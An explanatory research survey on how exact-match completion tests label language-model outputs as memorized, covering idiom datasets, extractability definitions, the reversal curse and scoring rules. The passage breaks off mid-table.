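# Separating memorized from non-memorized completions in pretrained language models by exact-match recall

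## What an exact-match label claims

To find out what a language model has retained from its training, researchers often give it the beginning of a text and check how it continues. For the proverb "no pain, no gain", the prompt is "no pain, no" and the target, the known continuation, is "gain". If the model's completion is "gain", the proverb goes into the memorized group. If the model gives any other completion, such as "problem", the proverb goes into the non-memorized group. Li, Zhao and Wen (2024), in *ROME*, sorted about 850 English idioms this way, including "no pain no gain", and compared the two groups in models of the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families. The sorting is quick and needs only the model and a list of texts. But calling a completion "memorized" is a claim about where it came from, which the test does not record.

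### From prompt to completion

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The early LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". These probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, so that the model better predicts the text in a very large corpus.

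This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. In practice, the boundary is a little blurred. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the non-chat release of Llama 3.1 70B went through some later training, so unlike Llama 2 70B, it is not strictly a base model.

The models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every token position. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the probabilities as softmax(E h), where h is that hidden state and E is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying E by h gives one score per token,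 and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no entry for "no pain, no gain" that a researcher could look up. Whatever it has retained of the proverb is somewhere in the weights, and even the people who train models usually cannot locate it, so researchers study outputs instead.

Producing an output also requires a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding repeatedly appends the most probable next token, so each prompt has one completion (ignoring small differences in hardware and numerical precision). Sampling instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different completions. Most work on memorization has used greedy decoding, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024).

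The same probabilities also give a graded measure. For a prompt p and a target s made of the tokens s₁ to sₘ, the generation probability is the product of the probabilities of the target tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sₘ | p, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Greedy decoding can produce a target for which this product is low and miss one for which it is high. Suppose a target has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the whole target every time, though the generation probability is only about 0.005, so random draws would yield the target roughly once in 200 attempts. If instead 49 of the tokens are nearly certain and one has probability 0.45 where another token has 0.5, the generation probability is close to 0.45, but greedy decoding never produces the target. An exact-match label under greedy decoding depends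 only on whether every target token ranks first.

### Two routes to the same word

A model can produce a correct completion by verbatim recall, because the wording was in its training data, or by generalisation, from patterns of language or knowledge that don't depend on having seen that wording. Haviv and colleagues illustrate the difference with "crying over spilt". Generalisation would allow anything that spills, such as wine, water or juice, while recall of the idiom gives "milk", so "milk" is fairly good evidence of recall. Completing "it's raining cats and" with "dogs" is much weaker evidence, because "cats" and "dogs" are so closely associated that a model might produce "dogs" without having trained on the idiom.

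"No pain, no gain" is an intermediate case. Many words could grammatically follow "no pain, no", and "problem" or "injury" would make sense, but the phrase's parallel structure and rhyme both narrow the options.

A model can also match longer targets without having memorized them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes sequences that follow a template, such as incrementing numbers or the index of chapters in a book. A model that has learned the template can reproduce such a sequence exactly even if it never appeared in training.

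Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, put the ambiguity into a formula. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side, the probability of the target after this prompt, can be large for two reasons. One is that P(s) is large, meaning the target is common and follows many different prompts. Their example is "The murder was committed by", which may be completed with "John Doe" because that is the usual placeholder name. The other is that the ratio P(p | s) / P(p) is large, meaning the target is specifically associated with this prompt. Only the second looks like memorization of the pair. The completion is the same string in both cases, so a test that compares strings cannot distinguish them.

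### The standard definition

The definition that most later work starts from is that of Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context from a model if there is a prompt p of k tokens such that

- the training data contain p followed directly by s, and
- the model produces s from p under greedy decoding.

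If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", then the number is extractable with four words of context. Carlini and colleagues drew passages from the Pile, the public 825-gigabyte corpus used to train the GPT-Neo models. They split each passage into a prefix and a 50-token suffix (about 25 words), gave a model the prefix, and counted the passage as extractable only if the model reproduced the suffix exactly. They preferred this definition to stricter ones largely because some of those require training hundreds or thousands of models.

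Both conditions are things one can check. Neither concerns the cause of the match, and a causal definition shows what is missing. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorization as the effect that training on a text has on the model's performance on that text:

memorization = Y(trained on the text) − Y(not trained on the text)

Let Y be 1 if the model completes the text exactly and 0 if it does not. For a text in the training data, a researcher can observe Y by running the model, but cannot observe what Y would be for the same model trained without that text, because that model does not exist. Lesci and colleagues point out that the extractability test in effect assumes this unobserved Y is 0. They think this is reasonable for a long and complex string, because the chance that greedy decoding would produce it without training on it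 approaches zero. They think it may not be reasonable for a short or simple string. Even "555-6789" is a run of fives followed by digits in order, which a model might produce from pattern alone. The assumption is about at its weakest for a one-word target such as "gain".

### When the training data are closed

Carlini and colleagues could check their first condition because the Pile is public. Outsiders can't do this for many widely used models. *Instella* (2025) notes that developers have released the weights of series such as LLaMA and Qwen, but that most such models come without their pretraining datasets. The same is true of Mistral and Gemma. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models whose makers release the data too. In an audit of 41 selected models, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) classed 27 as open in their weights only and 14 as open enough to support outside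 reproduction. Sometimes training data becomes known in other ways. Court records, for instance, show that Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data.

Li and colleagues dealt with closed training data by changing the definition of memorization. In their study, a text is memorized if the model fills in the missing word correctly, and a question is memorized if the model answers it correctly. They give two reasons for leaving the training data aside, the size of the corpora and the lack of access. Size is the weaker reason because sampling can get around it, whereas sampling still requires access to the data. They rely on an estimate that running a 6-billion-parameter model over an 800-gigabyte corpus would take more than 30 GPU-years, but that estimate is for testing every sequence. Carlini and colleagues had already tested samples of about 50,000 instead.

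Under the new definition, membership in the training data is only assumed. The assumption is very safe for "no pain, no gain", since a web-scale corpus of two trillion tokens, the size of LLaMA-2's, almost certainly contains the proverb. It is less safe for the name of a rare disease. The new definition also depends less on particular wording. A model that correctly answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may do so even though no training document contained that question followed by that word. "Memorized" has come to mean "answered correctly", which includes knowledge the model could express in many wordings as well as recall of a single wording.

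Whether an exact match indicates recall therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Haviv and colleagues, who had used idioms two years earlier without consulting the training data, argued that a correct completion is "highly likely" to involve recall when the text meets certain criteria. Even that likelihood holds only to the extent that the prompts meet the criteria.

### Membership, storage and extraction

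Discussions of memorization often run together three claims about a text:

- **Membership**: the text was in the training data.
- **Storage**: the model's weights encode that particular text, closely enough that some procedure could recover it.
- **Extraction**: a given prompt brings the stored text out.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorization from extraction. They use "memorization" for a property the model acquires in training and has whether or not anyone prompts for the text, and "extraction" for something the model does under a particular prompt. If a prompt really extracts a text, the model has memorized it, and if the model has memorized it, the text (or a near-duplicate) was in the training data, but neither implication holds in reverse.

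The three claims do not always hold together, as tests on two novels show. Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of the opening. Chance or general fluency cannot plausibly account for that, so all three claims hold. Lemley and Cooper then tried a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim*, with prompts of various lengths, and got no near-verbatim text. The model produced the names of characters that were not in the prompt, so it had retained something about the book, perhaps from the novel itself or from reviews. Membership holds here, but extraction failed, and it is unknown whether the model has stored any of the novel's wording. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from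 training.

An exact match alone does not establish extraction. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Repeat after me", followed by the text itself. A capable chat model returns the text whether or not it was in the training data, so the match is not evidence of storage. On their account, a match supports the claim of storage only when the model assigns the text a higher probability than it assigns to comparable text it never trained on. A researcher who has only the match has to argue for storage on other grounds, such as the length or oddity of the target.

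### What the label belongs to

Whether an idiom counts as memorized depends on the model being tested. Haviv and colleagues ran the same 814 idioms through two sizes of GPT-2, and the medium model completed 364 while the large one completed 392. At least 28 idioms were therefore labeled differently for the two models.

The prompt matters as much. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, under greedy decoding, continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. When the prompt was "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159", it got the first 824 digits right. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages they tested exactly from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. But Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that 32.7% to 41.5% of individual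 sequences were easier to extract with a shorter prefix.

The label also depends on the scoring rule. If the tokenizer splits a target word into several tokens, Haviv and colleagues require the model to predict only the first. Requiring the whole word would move some of those idioms from the memorized group to the non-memorized group, even with the same model and prompt.

So the label applies to a combination of model, prompt, decoding method and scoring rule. For the proverb, a researcher has observed that a certain model, run greedily on "no pain, no", produced "gain", and that "gain" equals the target under a stated rule. Inferring what the model has stored from this can go wrong in either direction. A false match is a prompt in the memorized group whose target the model produced without recall, as may happen with "dogs" after "it's raining cats and". A missed memory is a prompt in the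 non-memorized group whose target the model has stored, as would happen if a researcher gave GPT-2 "3.14159" and scored it on the first hundred digits of pi.

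## Choosing prompts whose answer has to be recalled

Researchers can reduce the risk of false matches before running any model by choosing texts that are hard to complete without recall. Haviv and colleagues tried to define suitable texts. They wanted one list for any model, so their criteria describe the text rather than the model's behavior on it.

### A single target and an irreducible prompt

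Take a sequence of n words, with the first n − 1 as the prompt and the last as the target. Haviv and colleagues require two things of it:

- **Single target**: the target is the only correct continuation, whatever text surrounds the prompt.
- **Irreducible prompt**: the target is the only correct continuation only if the prompt is complete. With a word removed or changed, other continuations become correct too.

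The prompt "Break a" fails the single-target criterion because "leg", "window", "promise" and "heart" are all correct completions, and only the surrounding text could show which one is meant.

"It's raining cats and" has a single target, "dogs", but the prompt is not irreducible, because "cats and" alone is enough to suggest "dogs".

"Crying over spilt" meets both criteria, according to Haviv and colleagues. Only "milk" completes the idiom, and they judge that "crying over" and "over spilt" have little connection to "milk" on their own.

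They argue, roughly, that a correct answer then implies recall. A completion based on generalisation always has plausible alternatives. For example, "To get there fast, you can take this" could continue with "route", "train" or "advice". If a prompt has only one possible continuation, a model that produces it must either have learned the link between that prompt and its target or have picked up a cue in the prompt, as "cats" is a cue for "dogs". Irreducibility rules out such cues, so recall is the likely explanation.

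The weak step in the argument is the one about alternatives. A model that has never seen the idiom could still complete "crying over spilt" with "milk", because milk is a common thing to spill. Under greedy decoding, the model gets a match whenever its top-ranked guess is the target, so the argument only works if such lucky guesses are rare. GPT-2 large, for instance, completed 48% of the idioms. If it guessed the target for 5% of the idioms it does not recall, about 94% of its matches would come from recall. If it did so for 25% of them, the figure would fall to about 64%. The two criteria are meant to keep this rate low, but they don't measure it.

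Idioms also meet the single-target criterion less well than the examples suggest. Haviv and colleagues use "play it by ear" as a main example, but "play it by the book" is also good English. Many idioms vary in form as well. In *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026) count passives, inserted adverbs, inserted adjectives and nominalizations alongside each idiom's base form. "Pop the question" keeps its meaning in the passive ("the question was popped by him"), while "kick the bucket" loses it. Inserted adjectives matter most here because they can put a different word directly after the prompt, as in "kick the proverbial bucket". This kind of variation mostly causes memorized idioms to be classified as non-memorized, as when a model has stored "play it by ear" but continues the prompt with "the".

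As a side effect, irreducibility also selects for recall of the whole sequence, so it excludes some texts that a model completes by recalling only part of it. For example, "spilt" is an unusual word, and a model might well predict "milk" after "spilt" alone because it has seen the two together so often. It would then be recalling a two-word fragment rather than guessing from meaning. Similarly, "drawing" is enough to suggest "board" in "go back to the drawing board".

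### How the filters produced 814 idioms

Haviv and colleagues gathered idioms from three existing datasets (MAGPIE, EPIE and the English part of LIdioms) and from the website of Education First, a language-teaching company. From MAGPIE, the largest source, they took only idioms with an annotation confidence above 75%, and left out those that people often use literally. They then applied three filters:

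- **Length.** They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, because short prompts often have several good continuations. This removed 48.5% of the candidates, and it is the rule that excludes "break a leg".
- **Predictable target.** They gave four pretrained models (GPT-2 medium, RoBERTa-base, T5-base and the ELECTRA-base generator) fragments of one to four words from each prompt. If at least three of the models could produce the target from a fragment, they dropped the idiom. This removed 6.1%, including "go back to the drawing board".
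- **Similarity.** They compared the target with each word of the prompt using GloVe embeddings, which assign similar vectors to words that occur in similar company. If the highest cosine similarity was above 0.75, they dropped the idiom. This removed 1.6%, including "boys will be boys" and "take it or leave it", where the target repeats a word of the prompt.

Haviv and colleagues put the total removed at 55.7%, although the three figures add up to 56.2%. They kept 814 idioms, so by either percentage they started with somewhat over 1,800.

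The crudest rule, a minimum length of four words, did most of the filtering. Length is only a proxy for whether a prompt has a single correct completion, and none of the filters tests that directly. The rule discards three-word idioms such as "spill the beans", even when their last word is fixed. It keeps "no pain, no gain", which has exactly four words, although the rhyme could help a model guess the last word. The similarity filter doesn't remove this idiom either, because GloVe has no information about rhyme.

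A different problem with the predictable-target filter is that its results depend on which models run it. A fragment that is too short for GPT-2 medium to predict the target may be enough for a LLaMA model trained on far more text. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, therefore run the fragment test on the model under study. If that model can predict the target from only part of the prompt, they drop the idiom for that model. They also lower the similarity threshold to 0.7, using a different set of embeddings, and exclude idioms that share a prompt, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game". This last rule checks the single-target criterion more directly than any of the original filters.

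This filtering removes most idioms. Of the 9,766 English idioms that Kim and colleagues took from Wiktionary, 2,546 (26%) remained for Qwen2.5-32B and 2,114 (22%) for GPT-4o. Because each model has its own list, a difference between two models' match rates may partly reflect a difference between their lists. A fixed list avoids this problem, but its prompts may not be irreducible for every model.

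### "Block in, block out"

Li and colleagues use a looser idea of memorization, which they call "block in, block out". The model takes in a text during training as a fixed block of words, and it shows memorization by reproducing the same block. This requires the text to have conventional wording, but it doesn't require the missing word to be hard to guess.

Li and colleagues use seven datasets. One is Haviv and colleagues' collection of idioms, though Li and colleagues count 850 idioms averaging 4.9 words, while the original has 814 averaging 4.7. Three more contain Tang poems (classical Chinese verse), proper nouns and disease terms, respectively. The other three test factual knowledge. PopQA contains short questions, and LAMA-UHN contains fill-in-the-blank statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is". CelebrityParent comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues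 (2023), who asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and obtained 1,573 child–parent pairs.

Measured against Haviv and colleagues' criteria, the seven compare roughly like this:

| Dataset | Single target? | Irreducible prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms | Mostly | Mostly, thanks to the filters |
| Tang poems | Yes, if only the original wording counts | Partly, since rhyme and parallel lines give cues |
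| Proper nouns | Usually | Often not |
| Disease terms | Usually | Often not |
| PopQA | No, since one fact has many wordings | Depends on the question |
| LAMA-UHN | No, for the same reason | Partly, since filters removed many helpful names |
| CelebrityParent | No, since a parent may have several children | Often not, since families share surnames |

The proper nouns are the clearest cases of prompts that fit the looser idea but not the criteria. One of the prompts is "Yale School __ Drama", with the target "of". Any model trained on enough text will have seen this fixed phrase, but a model that had never seen the word "Yale" could still supply "of" from grammar alone. Disease names raise a similar problem because many end in "disease" or "syndrome". A correct answer on such prompts is consistent with recall but is weak evidence for it.

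Models completed far fewer idioms when Li and colleagues removed a word from an arbitrary position instead of the end. GPT-style models learn to predict the next word from what precedes it, so filling a gap with text on both sides is unfamiliar to them. Some failures on such prompts probably come from the format and don't show whether the model has stored the phrase.

### The dispute over factual questions

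Haviv and colleagues consider factual questions unsuitable for isolating recall because models can guess many of the answers and facts can be worded in many ways. Guessing leads to false matches, and varied wording mostly causes exact matching to miss facts the model has memorized.

The evidence on guessing comes largely from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, report that BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Jean is a typical French name, so BERT could have guessed the answer from the name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, BERT answered "Italian".

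Poerner and colleagues therefore built LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") by deleting questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. They first removed every question whose answer appears in the name of its subject, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they then had BERT predict the language, country or city associated with each part of the person's name. If the correct answer was among the top three predictions, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

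BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% on the full set to 20.2% on LAMA-UHN. A variant that received a vector for each person or thing instead of its name scored almost the same on both, 29.1% and 28.2%. Much of BERT's original score therefore seems to have come from inferring answers from names, since the variant's score would also have dropped if the remaining questions were simply harder.

LAMA-UHN doesn't fully solve the problem for other models, because its name filter is based on what BERT associates with a name, and a LLaMA model may have other associations. (Haviv and colleagues illustrate the dataset with Jean Marais, the same name that Poerner and colleagues use to explain guessing.) The objection from guessing is also strong for some kinds of question and close to irrelevant for others. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) calls a fact easy if any of three weak predictors gets it right,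 including a Naive Bayes classifier and a BERT with all its pretrained weights reset. By that standard, 668 of 977 facts about native languages are easy, but only 2 of 702 facts about capitals are.

The wording of a factual query can allow several correct answers even when the benchmark lists only one. Haviv and colleagues took 17,855 statements from LAMA-UHN that end in the blank and have one listed answer. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of them correctly, or 4%, compared with 45% of the idioms. The researchers inspected 100 queries by hand and found that 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's five most probable tokens.

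When a prompt has several correct continuations, a model that has learned the fact can word it differently and get no match, which is a good reason to distrust the non-memorized group. It is a weaker reason to distrust the memorized group because, if anything, a model is less likely to produce the listed continuation by chance when several are correct.

Li and colleagues defend factual questions with a test on CelebrityParent. They put 1,513 questions of the form "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 8B, once on their own and once after the matching parent question, "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The numbers of correct answers were:

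| | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent questions | 755 | 554 |
| Child questions, with the parent question asked first | 673 | 441 |
| Child questions on their own | 248 | 106 |

Asking the parent question first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the child questions from 16% to 44%, and LLaMA-3 8B's from 7% to 29%. This can be read as support for using factual questions. The models evidently understand how parents and children are related, since they can use the relation when the context supplies it. If they fail without the context, they seem not to have memorized the fact, so their correct answers without context would come from memory.

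However, the context also contains the answer to the child question, because the parent question names Tom Cruise. If the model then answers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the whole fact is in the prompt, and the model only has to reverse it. Berglund and colleagues show that this requires no stored knowledge of the people involved. When they put statements about fictitious people in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed them with 97% to 100% accuracy. The rise from 248 to 673 in Li and colleagues' test is therefore what one would expect from reading the prompt. The model does have to recall the parent's name in the first exchange, but the rise doesn't measure that recall.

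Comparing the rows in which the prompt does not supply the answer gives better evidence of recall. GPT-3.5 named 755 parents but only 248 children, and LLaMA-3 8B named 554 parents and 106 children, though the family ties were largely the same. A model that worked out its answers from general knowledge of who is related to whom should not be so much better at naming parents than children.

Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", then prompted it with the descriptions and checked whether it gave the right names. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, and 0.0% of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. For the name-first facts, the correct name was no more probable than a random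 one.

Later work supports this. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text rather than to an inability to understand inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that even in models that learned to answer in both directions, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse are far apart, which suggests that the models store them separately.

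So at least some correct answers to factual questions depend on a particular association that the model met in training. This partly supports Li and colleagues, but the association doesn't depend on exact wording. Berglund and colleagues' models could answer phrasings held out of training, as long as the order matched training. That is recall of a fact, whereas Haviv and colleagues were looking for recall of a sequence of words. Separating these claims resolves much of the dispute. A correct answer about a celebrity's mother can be reasonable evidence that the model recalled the fact and almost no evidence of verbatim recall.

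CelebrityParent has flaws even as a test of facts. The question "Who is Elon Musk's mother?" contains half of its answer, Maye Musk. Li and colleagues also found that when the prompt included "I don't know" as an example answer, LLaMA 2 often gave that reply to questions asking for a parent's child, so they wrote a second prompt without it. Some of the gap between naming parents and naming children may therefore reflect how readily a model declines to answer.

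### Prompts cut from an open corpus

For models with published corpora, such as Pythia and OLMo, researchers can instead take prompts from the training data itself, so they can be certain that the passages were in it. For Pythia, the order of the training data is also known. *Pythia* (2023) counts how often given terms had occurred in the data up to each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Researchers could similarly check whether, and how many times, a passage had appeared in the training data before the checkpoint they are testing.

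How often a sequence appears in the training data affects the result, so its frequency is worth knowing. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) counts word sequences across the Pile and finds that Pythia-12B completes the more frequent ones more easily.

But a passage known to be in the corpus can still be a poor test of recall, because a passage drawn at random rarely has a single correct next word. Haviv and colleagues used random snippets of Wikipedia as a second comparison group, assuming that models have not memorized most natural text. Studies of corpus passages compensate by using longer targets. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage could guess each next token correctly 80% of the time, which is generous. It would guess 50 in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts. A long target therefore makes a lucky guess unlikely, much as the two criteria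 do for a single word. The calculation treats the guesses as independent, so it does not hold for templates and other regular text.

A sequence's absence from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will fail to complete it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes "lingering" sequences, which a model completes even when trained on data from which the researchers had filtered them out. Some of these are simple patterns that a model could continue without having memorized them.

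Idioms also work well with open corpora. With Pythia or OLMo, a researcher could count which words follow "crying over spilt" in the training data, and how often "spilt" alone precedes "milk". Both criteria would rest on counts instead of a judgment about English. Mi and colleagues similarly count the forms of each idiom in enTenTen, a large corpus of web text. For LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, such counts can only come from corpora other than the models' own training data.

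## Running the model and scoring the match

With a list of texts in hand, a researcher can sort them in eight steps. For the idiom "make a mountain out of a molehill", the steps are:

1. Cut the text into a prompt ("make a mountain out of a") and a target ("molehill").
2. Put worked examples before the prompt, or leave it bare.
3. Run the model with greedy decoding.
4. Stop after a fixed number of tokens, say four.
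5. Extract the answer. If the output is "molehill. It's", the answer is "molehill".
6. Normalise the answer and the target, for instance by putting both in lower case.
7. Compare them, and put the prompt in the memorized or the non-memorized group.
8. Store probabilities and hidden states for later comparisons of the two groups.

The first seven steps all involve choices that can change a label.

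### Cutting the text

The simplest choice is to remove the last word, so that the model only has to continue the text. Li and colleagues do this for idioms and for Tang poems, where the "word" is a single Chinese character. For proper nouns and disease terms, they remove the second-to-last word, probably because disease names tend to end in a generic word. In "Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome", for example, "Syndrome" is easy to guess, unlike "Immunodeficiency". This works less well for institutions because the second-to-last word can be "of", as in "Royal College of Art" and "Indian Institute of Technology", two of the three proper nouns they give as samples.

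Researchers choose where in a training text the prefix starts and how long the prefix and suffix are. Studies of Pythia such as *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* use the first 32 tokens of a sequence as the prefix and the next 32 as the suffix. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tests OLMo-2-1B with the first 25 tokens of a document and the next 25. Always starting at the beginning is easy to reproduce, but a model may recite a passage from one starting point and not from another. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) varies the starting point from 0 to 2,048 tokens into the text, the prefix from 50 to 5,000 tokens, and the suffix from 50 to 8,000. *Apertus* (2025) excludes suffixes with few distinct tokens for their length, since a model can continue repetitive text without recall.

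### Adding examples, or anything else, before the prompt

Li and colleagues give no examples for idioms and poems, because a gap at the end of a phrase needs no explanation. A gap in the middle does need one, so for proper nouns and disease terms they put eight solved examples before each prompt, such as "Alfred P. __ Foundation" followed by "Sloan". They use four to six examples for the factual datasets. The examples show the model that it should supply the missing word and stop, which reduces failures unrelated to memory.

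Examples can also interfere with the test. Two of the eight disease examples have the same prompt, "Acute __ Leukemia", once with the answer "Lymphoblastic" and once with "Myeloid". Both are correct, but under greedy decoding a model can give only one, so if both were test items, at least one would be classed as non-memorized. The CelebrityParent examples include "Name a child of Karen Lawrence", answered with "Jennifer Lawrence", and the dataset's sample questions include "Who is Jennifer Lawrence's mother?" Unless the researcher drops that question, the model can answer it from the examples in its context.

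Other text before the target also affects measured memorization. Chat models use a template that marks whose turn it is, and wrapping a prefix in that template places a marker between the prefix and the suffix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that this greatly lowers measured memorization compared with plain continuation. Adding retrieved text to the context can have a similar effect. In one case, picked because the change was large, it lowered Falcon-7B-instruct's probability of generating a 32-token suffix from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 77 billion. A base model and a bare prefix are therefore usually better for testing memorization from pretraining.

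The one exception to "bare" is Gemma models, which expect a special token at the start of every text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the user has to add this token explicitly. Typing out its name does not work, because the tokenizer treats the name as ordinary text.

### Running the model and stopping it

Li and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B), LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with greedy decoding at 32-bit precision, and used Qwen-1.5 models for the Chinese poems. Sampling would give each prompt a match rate instead of a single label. Models behind an API can give different outputs on repeated runs, and one remedy is to run each prompt five times.

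If the weights are available, a researcher can often skip generation and use teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the prompt and target together and reading off its prediction at each position. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that teacher forcing can overestimate how much a model reproduces, because after each error the model still gets the correct token as input for the next prediction. The paper uses teacher forcing only to find candidate passages, then checks each by generating 20 tokens from the prefix alone.

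However, teacher forcing and greedy decoding should agree on full exact matches. If every target token ranks first given the true tokens before it, greedy decoding produces the first target token, then the second, and so on to the end. Teacher forcing overestimates only partial scores, such as the share of tokens predicted correctly.

The output length also needs a limit. Li and colleagues allow one token for poems, eight for CelebrityParent and four for everything else. A high limit takes more computing time and leaves extra text to strip off, but a low one can cut an answer short. The answer to one of their disease examples is "Chondrodysplasia", which LLaMA-2's tokenizer could well split into more than four tokens. A model that had memorized such a word would still fail the match, so a low limit can make long words look less memorized than they are. The one-token limit for poems is safe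 only where the missing character is a single token.

### First token, first word or full string

Haviv and colleagues compare only the first token, so each idiom has one prediction and one hidden state to analyse. This also lets them test BERT alongside GPT-2. For BERT, they add a mask token and a period after the prompt. The drawback is that a completion can count as a match when the model gets the first piece of a word right and the rest wrong.

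Li and colleagues require the model to produce the missing word. Their four-token limit usually leaves room for more than one word, so for idioms they presumably compare the first word of the output. This is closer to what people mean by completing an idiom, but it requires a rule for where a word ends.

Requiring the full string to match suits answers of several words, such as names. It is the strictest of the three about added text, and it also rejects harmless variations, such as "Mary Pfeiffer" for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

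Normalisation can make exact matching less strict. Ignoring case and punctuation is reasonable because these differences rarely indicate whether the model recalled the phrase. Ignoring inflection, so that "gains" matches "gain", is harder to justify in a test of verbatim recall, because "no pain, no gains" is not the wording of the proverb. It also lets more outputs count as correct, which raises the risk of a chance match.

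The table below applies three rules to invented outputs for six idioms. The first-token rule compares tokens as they are. The other two ignore case, and the full-string rule compares everything up to the first punctuation mark. We assume that "molehill" splits into "mole" and "hill", and that every other target is a single token, different from its capitalised or plural form.

| Prompt | Target | Invented output | First token | First word | Full string |
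|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crying over spilt | milk | milk. | match | match | match |
| make a mountain out of a | molehill | mole. | match | no | no |
| think outside the | box | BOX. | no | match | match |
| it doesn't hurt to | ask | ask for help. | match | match | no |
| no pain, no | gain | gains. | no | no | no |
| play it by | ear | the book. | no | no | no |

Three of the six labels depend on the matching rule. The first-token and first-word rules each put three completions in the memorized group, but one group contains "molehill" and the other contains "box". Two rules can therefore have the same match rate and still label completions differently. If the researcher also ignored inflection, "gains" would become a match under the first-word and full-string rules, increasing their memorized groups to four and three, respectively.

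"Ask for help" is the most debatable case. The model may have recalled "it doesn't hurt to ask" and continued from there, or it may have produced an ordinary sentence that begins the same way. Either way, the completion counts as a match under the first-word rule but not under the full-string rule.

### Rules for longer passages

The usual rule for passages from a corpus is that every token of the suffix must match, but the required length varies. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 tokens, following Carlini and colleagues. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models built for studying memorization, uses 100.

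| Study | Prompt | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | Idiom without its last word | First token of the last word |
| Li and colleagues | Idiom without its last word | First word |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | 25 tokens | Next 25 tokens |
| *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* | 32 tokens | Next 32 tokens |
| Carlini and colleagues | 50 to 450 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
| Stoehr and colleagues | 50 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
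| *Hubble* | 50 tokens | Next 100 tokens |

A longer target makes a chance match less likely, but it also gives the model more opportunities to get a token wrong. The amount of text in 50 tokens also depends on the tokenizer. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, eight times as many as LLaMA-2's, so its tokens tend to be longer and 50 of them usually cover more words. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore measures every model's output in LLaMA-2 tokens. It also ignores differences in spacing, which can vary without any change in wording.

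Besides a yes-or-no label, researchers often record how close the model came. Suppose a model reproduces a 50-token suffix but leaves out the third token, a comma, and so has room for one extra token at the end. The common measures treat this output very differently:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | No match |
| Matching tokens before the first error | 2 of 50 |
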